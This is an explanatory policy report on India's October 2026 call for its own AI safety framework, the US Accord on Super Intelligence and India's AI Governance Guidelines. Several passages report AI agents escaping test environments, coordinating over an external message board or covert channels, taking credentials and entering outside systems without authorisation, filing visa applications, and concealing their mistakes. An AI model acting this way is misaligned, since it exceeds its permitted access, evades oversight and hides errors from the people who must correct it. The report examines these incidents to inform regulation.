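# The October 2026 call for an India-specific AI safety framework

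## What the Indian experts asked for in October 2026

An AI safety framework is the set of rules, company promises and institutions a country uses to try to prevent AI from causing serious harm. The European Union has written much of its framework into law, while the United States has so far relied on promises from the companies that build the most powerful systems. India has published principles but has no general AI law, and in autumn 2026 people in its technology industry argued publicly about which approach the country should take.

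On 4 October 2026 the Press Trust of India (PTI), a national news agency, reported that industry experts wanted India to build its own AI safety framework. Several outlets ran the story, including Business Standard, as *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (2026). The experts' statements (the October call) responded to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), which President Donald Trump and top executives of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had signed in Washington on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls over their models and external audits, in which an outside party checks their safety measures. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the signing to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation for its major AI developers. The Accord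 is a voluntary commitment that no regulator or court can enforce as such, unlike a binding rule, which creates a legal duty and gives a public authority the power to enforce it.

Rediff's *Why India Needs A Unique AI Safety Framework* (2026), another version of the PTI story, noted on 4 October that the government was already considering new legal frameworks for AI. On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that AI must be regulated and announced a consultation paper, according to Business Today's *‘Time has come’* (2026). Since the government's work was already under way, his announcement should not be read as a response to the experts.

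### India as a deployer

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) leads India's AI policy. It set out its approach in the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), hereafter the Guidelines, which state principles but create no new legal duties. The government also funds computing power, models, data and safety work through the IndiaAI Mission. The Union Cabinet approved the Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about 10,372 crore rupees (then roughly 1.25 billion US dollars) over five years. The Mission includes the IndiaAI Safety Institute, which works on safety testing, standards and evaluation.

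The main industry association is Nasscom, whose members range from large IT services companies to startups and the Indian offices of foreign firms. Nasscom had a position on AI governance well before the Accord. In June 2026 it held a closed-door consultation in New Delhi with a project of the United Nations human rights office. Prokerala's *Nasscom calls for practical implementation of AI governance* (2026) reported the association's view that countries like India have experience of deploying technology in "diverse, complex and resource-constrained environments", and that governance frameworks should be globally aligned but also workable in such places. The October call made much the same point more forcefully, and in opposition to an American pact.

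Much of the argument depends on the distinction between making a model and using one. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all train them. A deployer is a company or public body that uses a model, whether or not it built it. An Indian bank that answers its customers through a chatbot running on an American model is a deployer, and it has no say in how the developer trained that model.

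Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (23 September 2026) described India as "primarily a deployer of models developed elsewhere". Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) said that because India is not yet advancing the frontier of AI, wider adoption and its consequences are the more immediate concern. ChatGPT alone had 100 million weekly users in India in February 2026, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

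India also builds models. By late 2025, according to the government, the IndiaAI Mission offered Indian researchers and companies more than 38,000 specialised AI processors at subsidised prices. In February 2026 Sarvam, a startup that the Mission supports, presented a language model with 105 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). In Free Press Journal's *India Needs Strong AI Defence Capabilities Amid Rising Risks*, Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar urged India to speed up AI development while strengthening cybersecurity and regulation, because rogue actors could exploit increasingly powerful systems.

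It is unclear how far this effort can change India's position. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Shreya Joshi (2026) used the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates to argue that complete sovereignty over AI is unrealistic for most nations, though she did not think this meant they had to depend on the United States or China. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* described India's strategy as a pragmatic response to that limit, in which India builds on its digital public infrastructure (shared, state-backed systems for things like identity and payments) and makes services work across 22 languages, rather than trying to own every layer of the technology from chips to applications. India still wants national computing power, however, and *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh et al.) includes an essay on the tension between that ambition and the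 wave of data centre investment that followed the country's AI summit in February 2026.

Washington's view of India may be changing too. The consultancy The Asia Group, in *The Big Picture India's AI Trajectory From Consensus to Capability*, saw India's entry into Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI and semiconductor supply chains, as a sign that American officials no longer regard the country as only a market for other people's products. It also said India was hedging by striking mineral deals outside the initiative. "Deployer" therefore describes India's position in 2026, and a framework written entirely around that description could soon be out of date.

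### The four speakers

Srikanth Velamakanni, the most prominent of the speakers, chairs Nasscom and runs Fractal, a company that sells AI and data analytics to large businesses. He was worried that models are becoming more capable and more "agentic", which means that they carry out tasks on a computer by themselves instead of only answering questions. People are also giving them more access to systems and more freedom to decide. He told PTI that safety work has to stay ahead of these changes to prevent catastrophic risks.

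He proposed a domestic commitment that would serve as a building block for a global understanding of AI safety. Presumably the idea is that a country that has worked out its own commitments can bring them to a negotiation, instead of only accepting or rejecting what others have drafted. He suggested India could take its commitment abroad through its role in the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum on AI policy, and by building on the momentum from hosting the AI Impact Summit in February. His condition was that efforts to prevent the worst outcomes should not leave people in India and the Global South without access to frontier models.

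Many Nasscom members have a commercial interest in that condition because they sell services that run on foreign models, and a safety regime that restricted exports of those models would directly harm their business. The condition may still be right, since hospitals and schools would lose access as well. But the chairman of Nasscom has reason to prefer a framework that governs how companies use powerful models over one that limits who can have them. He considered voluntary measures insufficient by themselves, which is a firmer position on enforcement than one might expect from the head of a trade body.

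Soumen Mandal, principal analyst at the market research firm Counterpoint Research, gave the most concrete list. He said an Indian commitment should cover testing before deployment, independent audits, the reporting of serious problems, and named people who answer for AI-related risks. Testing should catch faults before anyone relies on the system, and an external audit checks whether the company did the testing and acted on the results. Incident reporting is for the faults that still get through. It means telling an authority or a shared database when a system causes or nearly causes serious harm, so that other users of the same model can learn of it. Naming the people responsible lets the authority know whom to ask.

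A deployer would struggle to meet Mandal's demands alone. A bank can test how a model handles loan questions in Tamil, but it usually cannot inspect the training data or find out what the developer's own safety tests showed. An auditor hired by the bank would have the same problem. When something goes wrong, the bank may see the harm first, while the developer has the technical means to explain it. Mandal's demands would therefore need a second set of duties on the developer, at least to pass on test results and cooperate in investigations, so that the named person at the bank is not held responsible for something he or she cannot inspect.

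Mandal was also the speaker most comfortable with the American example. He said India did not need to copy the US model but could take inspiration from it. His list and the Accord both include external audits, and the Accord's board-level oversight is close to his idea of named responsibility. Counterpoint studies technology markets and has no obvious stake in any one of these rules, although technology companies are the likely buyers of its research.

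Amit Khanna, a partner who leads automation work at the advisory firm Grant Thornton Bharat, said that India concentrates on applications rather than major foundational models (the large general-purpose models that others build on). He therefore asked that AI work reliably in vernacular languages and across India's cultural settings, and that it not exploit what he called the "AI knowledge asymmetry" in the population.

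The second demand concerns asymmetry of knowledge, which exists when one side of a dealing knows much more than the other. For example, a first-time borrower may hear the terms of a loan from a fluent voice agent in her own language. She may not know that she is talking to a machine, or that it can state a false interest rate as confidently as a true one, but the lender knows both. Khanna's demand would forbid the lender to profit from that gap. Better accuracy alone would not satisfy the demand, because a perfectly accurate agent could still press people into loans they do not understand. Khanna's firm advises companies on technology and would probably find work under any framework that requires assessments and records from them.

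Ganesh Gopalan is co-founder and chief executive of Gnani.ai, which makes voice AI for Indian languages. He told PTI that a framework should hold foreign developers of frontier models to the same rules as Indian developers, because both sell to the same customers. He has an obvious stake in this, as he said himself, but the demand has merit. If Indian regulators can easily reach a startup in Bengaluru but not a developer in San Francisco, strict rules would constrain the smaller company but not the more widely used model. That would burden the domestic industry while making users little safer.

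Gopalan's demand is hard to reconcile with Khanna's premise, however, because nobody would need to equalise the rules for models if India only built applications. In 2025 the IndiaAI Mission selected both Gnani.ai and Fractal to develop foundational models with public support, so two of these four speakers lead companies that both make and deploy models. They have reason to care about rules on models as well as rules on use, and each may want one set of rules to be stricter than the other.

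Not all of the demands are specific to India. Khanna's depend on the country's languages and on who its users are, but Mandal's list would suit Brazil or Canada just as well, and any government with a domestic AI industry might hear Gopalan's complaint. Velamakanni wants the process to end in an international understanding. The headline of Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026) suggests a firmer break with Washington than the speakers' statements do. The speakers all thought India should decide for itself what goes into its commitment, but much of what they would include is already common in AI governance.

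### Which harms, and who should be at the table

Rediff's summary of the PTI story divided the experts' main concerns into catastrophic and individual harms. The catastrophic harms were large-scale cyberattacks, election interference and attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids. The individual harms were deepfakes (audio, images or video that AI has made or altered to pass for a real person or event), fraud and privacy breaches.

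Individual and catastrophic harms need different kinds of rules. Individual harms tend to happen through an application or platform in India, to a person whom an Indian authority can identify, and often in an Indian language. A regulator can require a bank to verify callers or a platform to take down a faked video. Large cyberattacks are harder to regulate this way because the attacker may be in another country and use a model that no Indian company deployed. A commitment among Indian companies would not bind that attacker. India could still prepare its defences and press developers to limit misuse. The experts named both kinds of harm, but an application-focused framework covers the individual ones far better than the catastrophic ones.

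Rediff reported that the experts wanted government, industry, academia, civil society and users involved, not just AI companies. By contrast, a president and the heads of six companies signed the Accord. Wider participation would also help meet the experts' specific demands. A linguist or a consumer group is more likely than a model developer to notice that a voice agent misleads speakers of a minority dialect. Khanna's concern about users who know little about AI is also hard to act on without hearing from those users.

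The four speakers came from a much narrower circle: a trade association chairman who runs an AI company, a startup founder, a market analyst and a consultant. None of them spoke for workers, patients or voters. PTI's reporter chose these few people, so the story cannot show how many Indian companies agree with them, let alone what the public thinks. The speakers also did not put forward a draft, so people who disagree about the details could endorse the same short quotation. "Commitment" could mean a pledge among companies or a compact with the government, and "independent audit" could mean a review by a firm that the company pays or an inspection by a public body.

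The story is better evidence of what prominent industry figures were prepared to say publicly within a week of the Accord. When the chairman of the main trade association calls for stronger safety measures, member companies will find it harder to claim that Indian industry wants none. Others had made part of the argument before the Accord existed, so the October call is less likely to have been only a reaction to the news. On 18 September, Prokerala's *AI must deliver for ordinary Indians* (2026) reported a speech in Seattle by Vinay Kwatra, India's ambassador to the United States. He told technology executives that "what works in Bay Area and Seattle will not work in India". He said that much of the population would encounter AI as users, and that a small grocer would pay 300 rupees a month for it only if it produced a useful result. Kwatra was talking about adoption, not safety, but like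 Khanna he began with the user.

### Does an application-led country need different rules?

The first argument for different rules concerns what companies control. The Accord asks companies to monitor their own models and set up teams to oversee them, which makes sense for a company that trains a frontier model. Most Indian companies choose an existing model, connect it to their data and decide what it may do. A copy of the Accord would ask them to promise things they cannot do, and it would leave out decisions they control, such as whether a human reviews a rejected loan application. The experts seem clearly right on this point.

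Chetan Mangalwedhe, founder of TalentiFi-X, told Business Standard in September that a blanket AI law could burden startups and global capability centres, the offices in India where multinational companies do engineering and back-office work. Neither group trains frontier models. If the law treated them as though they did, they would spend money on paperwork about risks they can do little to reduce. Mangalwedhe would keep measures for the model layer voluntary for now and put binding rules on the deployment layer, especially in hiring, credit, insurance and public services.

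Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the AI testing company AiEnsured, said in the same article that tests in India would have to account for language, regional accents, gender, caste, religion and socioeconomic differences. A developer in California may never think to check whether a hiring tool gives lower scores to applicants whose surnames signal a particular caste, so this check probably won't happen unless someone in India runs it. Padmanabhuni's company sells testing, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but the need for these tests does not depend on who runs them.

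Padmanabhuni also wanted binding oversight of frontier AI. He thought it mattered even before India develops models at that scale, because deploying foreign models brings risks. This is the start of a reply to the application-led argument. Deployers in Mumbai and Munich may be running the same model, and if it has learned to conceal its mistakes, both have the problem.

Events in the summer of 2026 strengthened this reply, because they involved AI behaviour that had nothing to do with the user's language or the application's purpose. Business Standard reported that AI agents had escaped their developer's closed test environment, coordinated through an external message board and gained access to credentials linked to Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. In September OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected behaviour, including models that concealed mistakes and models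 that acquired credentials without permission.

In *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (2026), B. Ravindran and Jayat Joshi traced rogue behaviour by agents to training runs that nobody had properly checked. Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras, chaired the committee that drafted the Guidelines. If they are right, a deployer can contain the fault but cannot remove it. An Indian company can, for instance, deny an agent access to its payment system or require a person to approve each transfer, but the model will still have the same tendency when the next customer uses it. Ravindran and Joshi therefore wanted India to have independent checks on AI systems and tiered rules on access to them, although India trains few of these models.

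Ten days after the October call, Sunil Mittal, the chairman of the telecoms company Bharti Airtel, made a similar argument for global regulation. Rediff's *Bharti Airtel Chairman Calls For Urgent AI Regulation Before Accidents Occur* (2026) reported that he wanted a framework like the one for aviation and thought it foolish to wait for an accident before putting safeguards in place. Velamakanni had also cited aviation as an industry where competent regulators improved safety without stopping innovation.

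The comparison with aviation is useful because aviation combines common rules with local ones. The authority in the country that designs an airliner certifies the type, and other countries largely build on that work. Each country then supervises the airlines it licenses, including their pilots and maintenance. India's regulator does not have to redo the design review, but it does need to know that somebody competent has done one. If AI were regulated in the same way, India could concentrate on how hospitals, banks and government offices use a model, provided that a trustworthy body elsewhere had tested the model and shared the results.

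AI has no such body with authority across borders. The Accord's external audits may fill part of that gap, but they rest on promises that American companies made to an American president, which India cannot enforce. An Indian framework limited to applications would rely on those promises. The picture caption to Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), an opinion article from 1 October, warns that if India waits, others will define AI safety for the developing world, and "India will inherit their answers".

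Mangalwedhe accepted that the answer for India would change when an Indian lab trains a model at frontier scale, or when a deployed system causes systemic harm in India, in areas such as credit, health or critical infrastructure. A regulator can watch for the first in advance, but the second becomes visible only after the harm has happened, and Mittal called that kind of waiting foolish. The delay might be tolerable for a biased hiring tool, since a regulator can order a correction and the company can reopen the rejected applications. It is much less tolerable for an attack on a power grid, which the experts placed near the top of their list of harms.

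## The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The pact that the Indian experts did not want to copy is two pages long, including a page for signatures. Trump published it on Truth Social late on 29 September 2026, and Mascellino (2026) summarised its terms closely the next day in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Duball called the same pact the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as did Londono (2026) in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*.

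In the Accord, "super intelligence" refers broadly to AI because Trump prefers that name, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) pointed out in *AISN #83*. The Accord therefore applies to the frontier models that companies train and sell today, not only to superintelligence in AI researchers' usual sense of a system that outperforms people at nearly everything. On the day of the signing, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and asked Congress to put the new term into law, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

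### Who signed

Six executives signed alongside Trump: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI and president Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the keynote at the company's developer event that day. Later White House statements list SpaceX where the September reports listed xAI, because xAI is now part of SpaceX.

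More companies came to the White House than signed the Accord (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, 2026). *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended without signing. This matters in India because many companies there rent access to AI models through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. A bank in Mumbai that uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud gets whatever benefit OpenAI's promises bring, but Microsoft has promised nothing under the Accord about its own models or its cloud service.

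The Accord seems to have started with Zuckerberg. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, cited a source who said that Zuckerberg began thinking about a pact the week before, at a White House state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Stan reported that Zuckerberg then drafted the text. The Accord may be so short because a week left little time to work out who may act as an auditor or what a board should publish.

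### The layers of control

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes the same four layers as Mascellino, in nearly the same words. They resemble the arrangement in banks, where some staff run the controls, a separate team checks their work, an outside auditor checks it again, and a board committee hears from all of them.

Under the Accord's internal controls, a company's staff monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned (behaves as its developers intend), both during training and after customers start using it. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways. The last aim reflects recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without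 authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed test incidents of their own. If a model in training became able to plan a break-in at an electricity supplier, for example, staff should detect this and deal with it. But neither Mascellino nor Open Magazine lists a level of danger at which the company must stop training or hold the model back, so the company decides that for itself.

An internal team then checks whether the monitoring and detection work as intended, and whether anyone has fixed the problems they revealed. The Accord calls for this team to be "empowered", which could mean a right to delay a release or only access to the records. The difference matters because a warning is of little use if managers can ignore it. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's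 models began hacking outside systems.

In the external audit, an independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working, which is narrower than certifying that a model is safe. An auditor could find that a company's monitoring works as designed, even if the design misses a serious danger. The company also chooses the auditor. Listed companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but the law sets accounting standards, regulators inspect the audit firms, and shareholders can read the auditor's opinion. AI auditing has no equally settled standards, and neither summary of the Accord mentions a duty to publish the results.

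The reports go to an independent committee of the company's board. The committee hears from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external reviewers, and it must make sure the company fixes the problems they find. This is probably the most useful part of the design, since it lets a safety team reach directors when executives will not listen. How well it works depends on how independent those directors are. Zuckerberg, for example, holds most of the voting power at Meta, so directors who defied him could lose their seats.

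Finally, the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share best practices. They could use the meetings to settle much of what the layers leave open, such as which tests are good enough for a model that can write attack code. Neither summary mentions users, independent researchers or other governments taking part.

If one of these checks fails, the next is supposed to catch the problem. The Accord provides no remedy if they all fail or if a company never sets them up. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, found no clear penalties in it, and Mascellino noted that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

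### What "morally binding" means

Trump told reporters that the Accord was "morally binding". Moral pressure can work on companies that care about their reputation, as all six do. But customers and journalists can only apply it if they can see whether a company has kept its promise, and under the Accord the findings go to the company's own board.

American consumer law may give the promises a little legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, and it has often treated a broken privacy promise as deception. A company that announced an external audit and never arranged one might face a similar charge. The case would concern whether the company misled customers, not whether its model was dangerous. An Indian bank could not sue under the FTC's statute, which only the agency can enforce.

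Under the four layers, each company monitors itself, hires its own auditor and reports to its own directors. Rivals such as Google and OpenAI do not inspect each other's controls, and they act together only when they meet to discuss standards. Trump's term "self-policing" is therefore more accurate than his remark the same day that "they're really gonna be policing each other", quoted in IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026).

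The signatories described the accord differently. Zuckerberg called it "a start" and said it was something the whole industry could agree on, not the only thing the companies would ever do. Amodei, who has called for slower development of frontier models, said the technology had very real risks and the mechanism for addressing them was "still under discussion", although he had just signed it. He presumably regarded the four layers as a minimum, and Basu reported that he too called the accord only a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, sounded more satisfied and said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

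The text supports both readings. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the signatories as writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. The signatories set no date for this and named no event that would trigger it.

### The commitments of 2023

In July 2023, under President Joe Biden, the White House had already collected a longer list of voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test models internally and externally before release, to protect model weights (a model's parameters, which a thief could copy and run) and to share information about risks. They also promised to report publicly on what their models could and could not do, and to develop watermarks or other ways to identify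 AI-generated audio and images. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, Adobe and IBM, joined that September, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. Of the six companies in the Accord, only xAI had not made commitments in 2023.

The 2023 commitments listed things companies should do for the public, while the Accord mainly covers oversight within companies. The Accord is better on internal organisation because it includes a board committee to receive the auditors' reports, which the 2023 commitments did not. It is weaker on openness and has nothing comparable to the 2023 promise on watermarks.

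Biden's officials also said they had consulted around twenty governments, including India's, about the 2023 commitments. The Accord was signed about a week after Zuckerberg's idea, which left hardly any time for such consultation. In October 2023 Biden followed the commitments with an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An Indian company that plans around American safety measures has to allow for the possibility that the next president will drop them.

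### What has happened since the signing

On the day of the signing, Trump spoke of appointing a "czar" and a committee of about ten people to oversee the effort. Five days later he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The director of national intelligence and the FTC chairman would lead it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). PTI happened to report the October call the day he announced the task force.

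The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. It has 120 days from then, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and "dual-use" applications (those with both civilian and military or harmful uses); and control of and accountability for models.

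According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. He and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the Accord. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training). The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned all the companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes, but no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting.

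The Accord's own promises had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies again. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company had agreed to do.

| Layer | By 31 December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | Have minimum internal standards in place |
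| Internal team | Form the team | Nothing further due |
| External audit | Hire an auditor | Nothing further due |
| Board committee | Nothing due | Aim to meet and review compliance |

*Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Semafor report as saying that the meeting "adds heft" to the Accord. It does in one respect, since anyone can check in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the companies have set no date for finishing an audit, and Faisal added that there is no deadline for putting the safeguards fully into practice. The wording on the boards is softer still. In the White House statement that Reuters reported, carried in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim" to have its committee meet.

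None of these December accounts names an auditor that a company has hired or reports any step to turn the Accord into law. According to Faisal, the companies will now communicate with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. This should make it easier to agree on common standards, but it also puts an industry body between the government and the companies it wants to hear from.

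### Criticisms and replies

The most obvious criticism is that the companies wrote and signed unenforceable promises after a series of incidents at their own firms. Basu called those incidents the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI already had safety staff when their models got out of test environments, so critics can reasonably ask what another set of internal controls would change.

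Zuckerberg answered that the companies needed something they could all accept. His argument has some merit, because six rivals rarely agree on anything within a week, and a stricter text might have lost some of them. Microsoft and Amazon did not agree even to this one. The external audit and the board committee would also add checks beyond the staff who failed to prevent the earlier incidents. But this defence depends on the companies doing more later, and they have not said when they would.

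Trump defended the light touch by arguing that the United States was far ahead of China and would stay ahead unless it was "stupid" and forced companies into other countries. He was talking mostly about where companies build data centres. That choice depends heavily on electricity, land and planning permission, and a company seems unlikely to move its data centres abroad because it had to publish an auditor's summary. His argument is stronger against rules that would delay or forbid new models than against the modest duties missing from the Accord.

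Another objection, raised by Faisal, is that the December announcement refers to controls in "critical areas" without defining them. The criticism is partly fair. The Accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, so the companies know roughly which risks to test for, but each company can choose what to measure and what result counts as a pass. Two companies could therefore run very different tests and both report that their controls worked. The minimum standards due in January are internal and need not match each other.

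Londono, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, viewed the framework more favourably. He considered it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but noted that it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered. That seems a fair assessment for the United States, where Congress could still legislate and the task force can call the companies in. India can do neither with the signatories' American headquarters, so it has more reason to care about the unanswered questions.

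### What a country of deployers would miss

The Accord gives Indian users some protection because the developers' controls apply to the model wherever people use it. If Anthropic finds and removes a dangerous tendency during training, a hospital in Chennai benefits as much as one in Chicago. Zuckerberg said the companies wanted to give "the American people and our customers" confidence, and many of those customers are Indian.

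However, neither Mascellino's summary nor Open Magazine's mentions any duty to inform those customers. A developer does not have to give deployers the test results they would need to meet Mandal's demands, even when the auditor has found a fault in the controls. A large Indian bank might get this information by requiring it in its contract, but a small company that buys access online on standard terms would have little chance of doing so.

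Incident reporting has a similar gap because it is not one of the four layers, and the system Michael is building sends warnings to the US government. If a model used by insurers in both countries started leaking customer data, the developer might warn the US government within hours, while the Indian insurer and its regulator learned of it from the news. India would have to negotiate for access to those warnings or require developers to report separately to an Indian authority.

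Neither summary mentions languages, and the companies have not promised to test in any particular one. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Marathi is arguably poorly aligned, so the internal controls should catch it, but they would do so only if somebody tested the model in Marathi. The companies have also not promised to test for caste, accent or the other local differences that Padmanabhuni wanted tests to cover.

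The Accord also omits deepfakes, fraud and election interference. It lists cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that enter systems they should not. These overlap with the large-scale cyberattacks that the Indian experts feared, but not with the harms an ordinary person in India is most likely to face. A company whose tool was used to make a convincing fake video could pass an external audit of its controls on hacking and weapons without the auditor examining that tool. Including the 2023 watermarking promise would at least have raised the issue of deepfakes.

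The Accord also covers only the companies that signed it. Indian deployers can choose models from Chinese and European developers or from Indian startups, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. After someone downloads a model, its developer cannot monitor how that copy is used or switch it off. The Accord's deployment controls depend on the developer running the model, so even a signatory could not fully keep its promise to apply them to an open-weight model.

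## India's existing guidelines and its AI Safety Institute

India already had a framework when the experts called for one. MeitY published the Guidelines in November 2025 and presented them again around the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, which is why some official statements give the later date. They cover much of what the experts asked for, but they are not binding, and much of what was needed to implement them was still only planned in early 2026.

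The committee that wrote the Guidelines worked from an earlier draft that had received more than 2,500 public comments. MeitY lists the committee's members as Ravindran, who chaired it, officials, fellows of the government think tank NITI Aayog, a technology lawyer and the co-founder of a software industry think tank. Consumer groups and trade unions could comment on the draft but had no seats on the committee.

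### Seven principles and the laws India already has

The committee took its seven principles, or "sutras", from an August 2025 report on AI in finance by a committee of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank. The first is that nobody will adopt AI at scale without trust. "People first" means that humans should keep final control of AI systems as far as possible. The fairness principle concerns discrimination, and the accountability principle concerns who answers for harm. "Understandable by design" calls for explanations that users and regulators can follow, and the principle of safety, resilience and sustainability includes early warning when a system behaves abnormally.

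The remaining principle, "innovation over restraint", gives responsible innovation priority over caution, "all other things being equal". That condition makes the principle weaker than its name suggests. For example, the principle does not settle a hospital's choice between two diagnostic tools if the more useful one is also more dangerous. Still, it reflects the committee's advice to regulators, which was to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they were necessary.

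India's general approach, according to MeitY, is to govern the applications of AI through the regulator of each sector and to leave the underlying technology alone. The committee therefore saw no need for a separate AI law "at this stage". It thought the Information Technology Act and the criminal code could deal with people who use deepfakes to impersonate others, and that data protection law covered the use of personal data to train models without consent. (The government has since moved towards legislation, and the minister promised his consultation paper within a month, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026).)

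The committee also found gaps in existing law. India bans prenatal tests to determine sex because families have used them to abort girls. An AI model that analyses radiology images could reveal the sex of a foetus to someone trying to get around the ban, so the committee asked for a review of that law.

Another gap concerns liability. The Information Technology Act protects intermediaries, such as social media platforms, from liability for other people's content as long as they do not choose its recipients or alter it. Chatbots write their own answers, and the committee doubted that this protection would cover many such systems. It proposed graded liability, in which responsibility depends on what a company does, how much risk it could foresee and how careful it was. This could divide responsibility between an Indian bank and the American developer of its chatbot, but the committee did not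 say what the grades should be, and courts would have little guidance until Parliament or a regulator set them.

### Indian risks, incidents and voluntary measures

The committee sorted the risks of AI into malicious use, discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic risks such as market concentration, loss of control, and threats to national security. It singled out children, whom recommendation systems keep engaged at the expense of their well-being, and women, who are most harmed by sexual deepfakes. It also warned that AI agents might coordinate through covert channels. The warning came months before the incident in which agents did so on an external message board.

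MeitY recommends audit trails and human review at critical decision points to guard against loss of control. The committee suggested automatic circuit breakers where a person would be too slow, as in high-speed share trading. A deployer can put all of these in place without the developer's help.

The committee considered an India-specific risk framework critical but did not write one. It recommended that the government develop the framework from evidence of actual harm, and proposed a national database of AI incidents to supply that evidence. Sector regulators and other authorised bodies would keep local databases in a common format, and the central system would query them. If a hospital in Pune and another in Patna reported the same error in a diagnostic tool, an analyst could see that the tool was at fault, not the staff at either hospital.

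Organisations could report confidentially and without fear of penalties. Aviation uses similar protections because pilots are more likely to admit a near miss if they won't lose their licence for it. But airlines must report serious accidents, while the committee only wanted to encourage AI reports, so a company could still choose not to report an incident if it expected the report to frighten its customers.

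Work on a common format for reporting AI incidents had started before the Guidelines appeared. Grover (2025), in *Incident reporting is coming soon to an AI platform near you*, described a draft standard from the Telecommunications Engineering Centre, the technical arm of the telecoms department. The standard is meant for recording and classifying AI failures, unexpected results and the harmful effects of automated decisions.

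The committee preferred to start with voluntary commitments from companies. It wanted the government to reward companies that adopted safeguards by offering them certification, technical help and access to regulatory sandboxes, where they could test new products under supervision and with some legal immunity. It also counted on pressure from competitors, civil society and parliamentary hearings.

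On paper, the Guidelines' approach is more open than the Accord's. Companies would publish transparency reports on the risks their systems pose in India and give regulators any sensitive parts in confidence, whereas under the Accord auditors' findings go to the company's own board. However, the Accord has named signatories and, since December, some deadlines. The Guidelines address everyone who develops or deploys AI in India, so any one company can easily assume they are meant for somebody else.

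The committee expected some voluntary measures to become mandatory as the industry matured, with sector regulators enforcing them. It added that MeitY "may publish a schedule to ensure compliance" over the following nine to twelve months, a period that ended in November 2026. The October call thus came when the ministry should have been asking whether companies had complied, by the committee's timetable.

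The Guidelines also favour a techno-legal approach, in which engineers build a legal requirement into the system. The committee's main example was an Indian data-sharing architecture in which data moves only with a digital token that records the owner's consent. A similar architecture for AI could stop a developer from training on someone's bank records without permission. The committee acknowledged that this would do little about what a model does after training, which is when most of the harms on the experts' list occur.

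### The proposed bodies and progress so far

The committee proposed an AI Governance Group, a small permanent body under the government's principal scientific adviser, to coordinate policy across ministries and regulators. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise the group on new capabilities, risks and gaps in the law. The IndiaAI Safety Institute would do the technical work, and enforcement would stay with the sector regulators.

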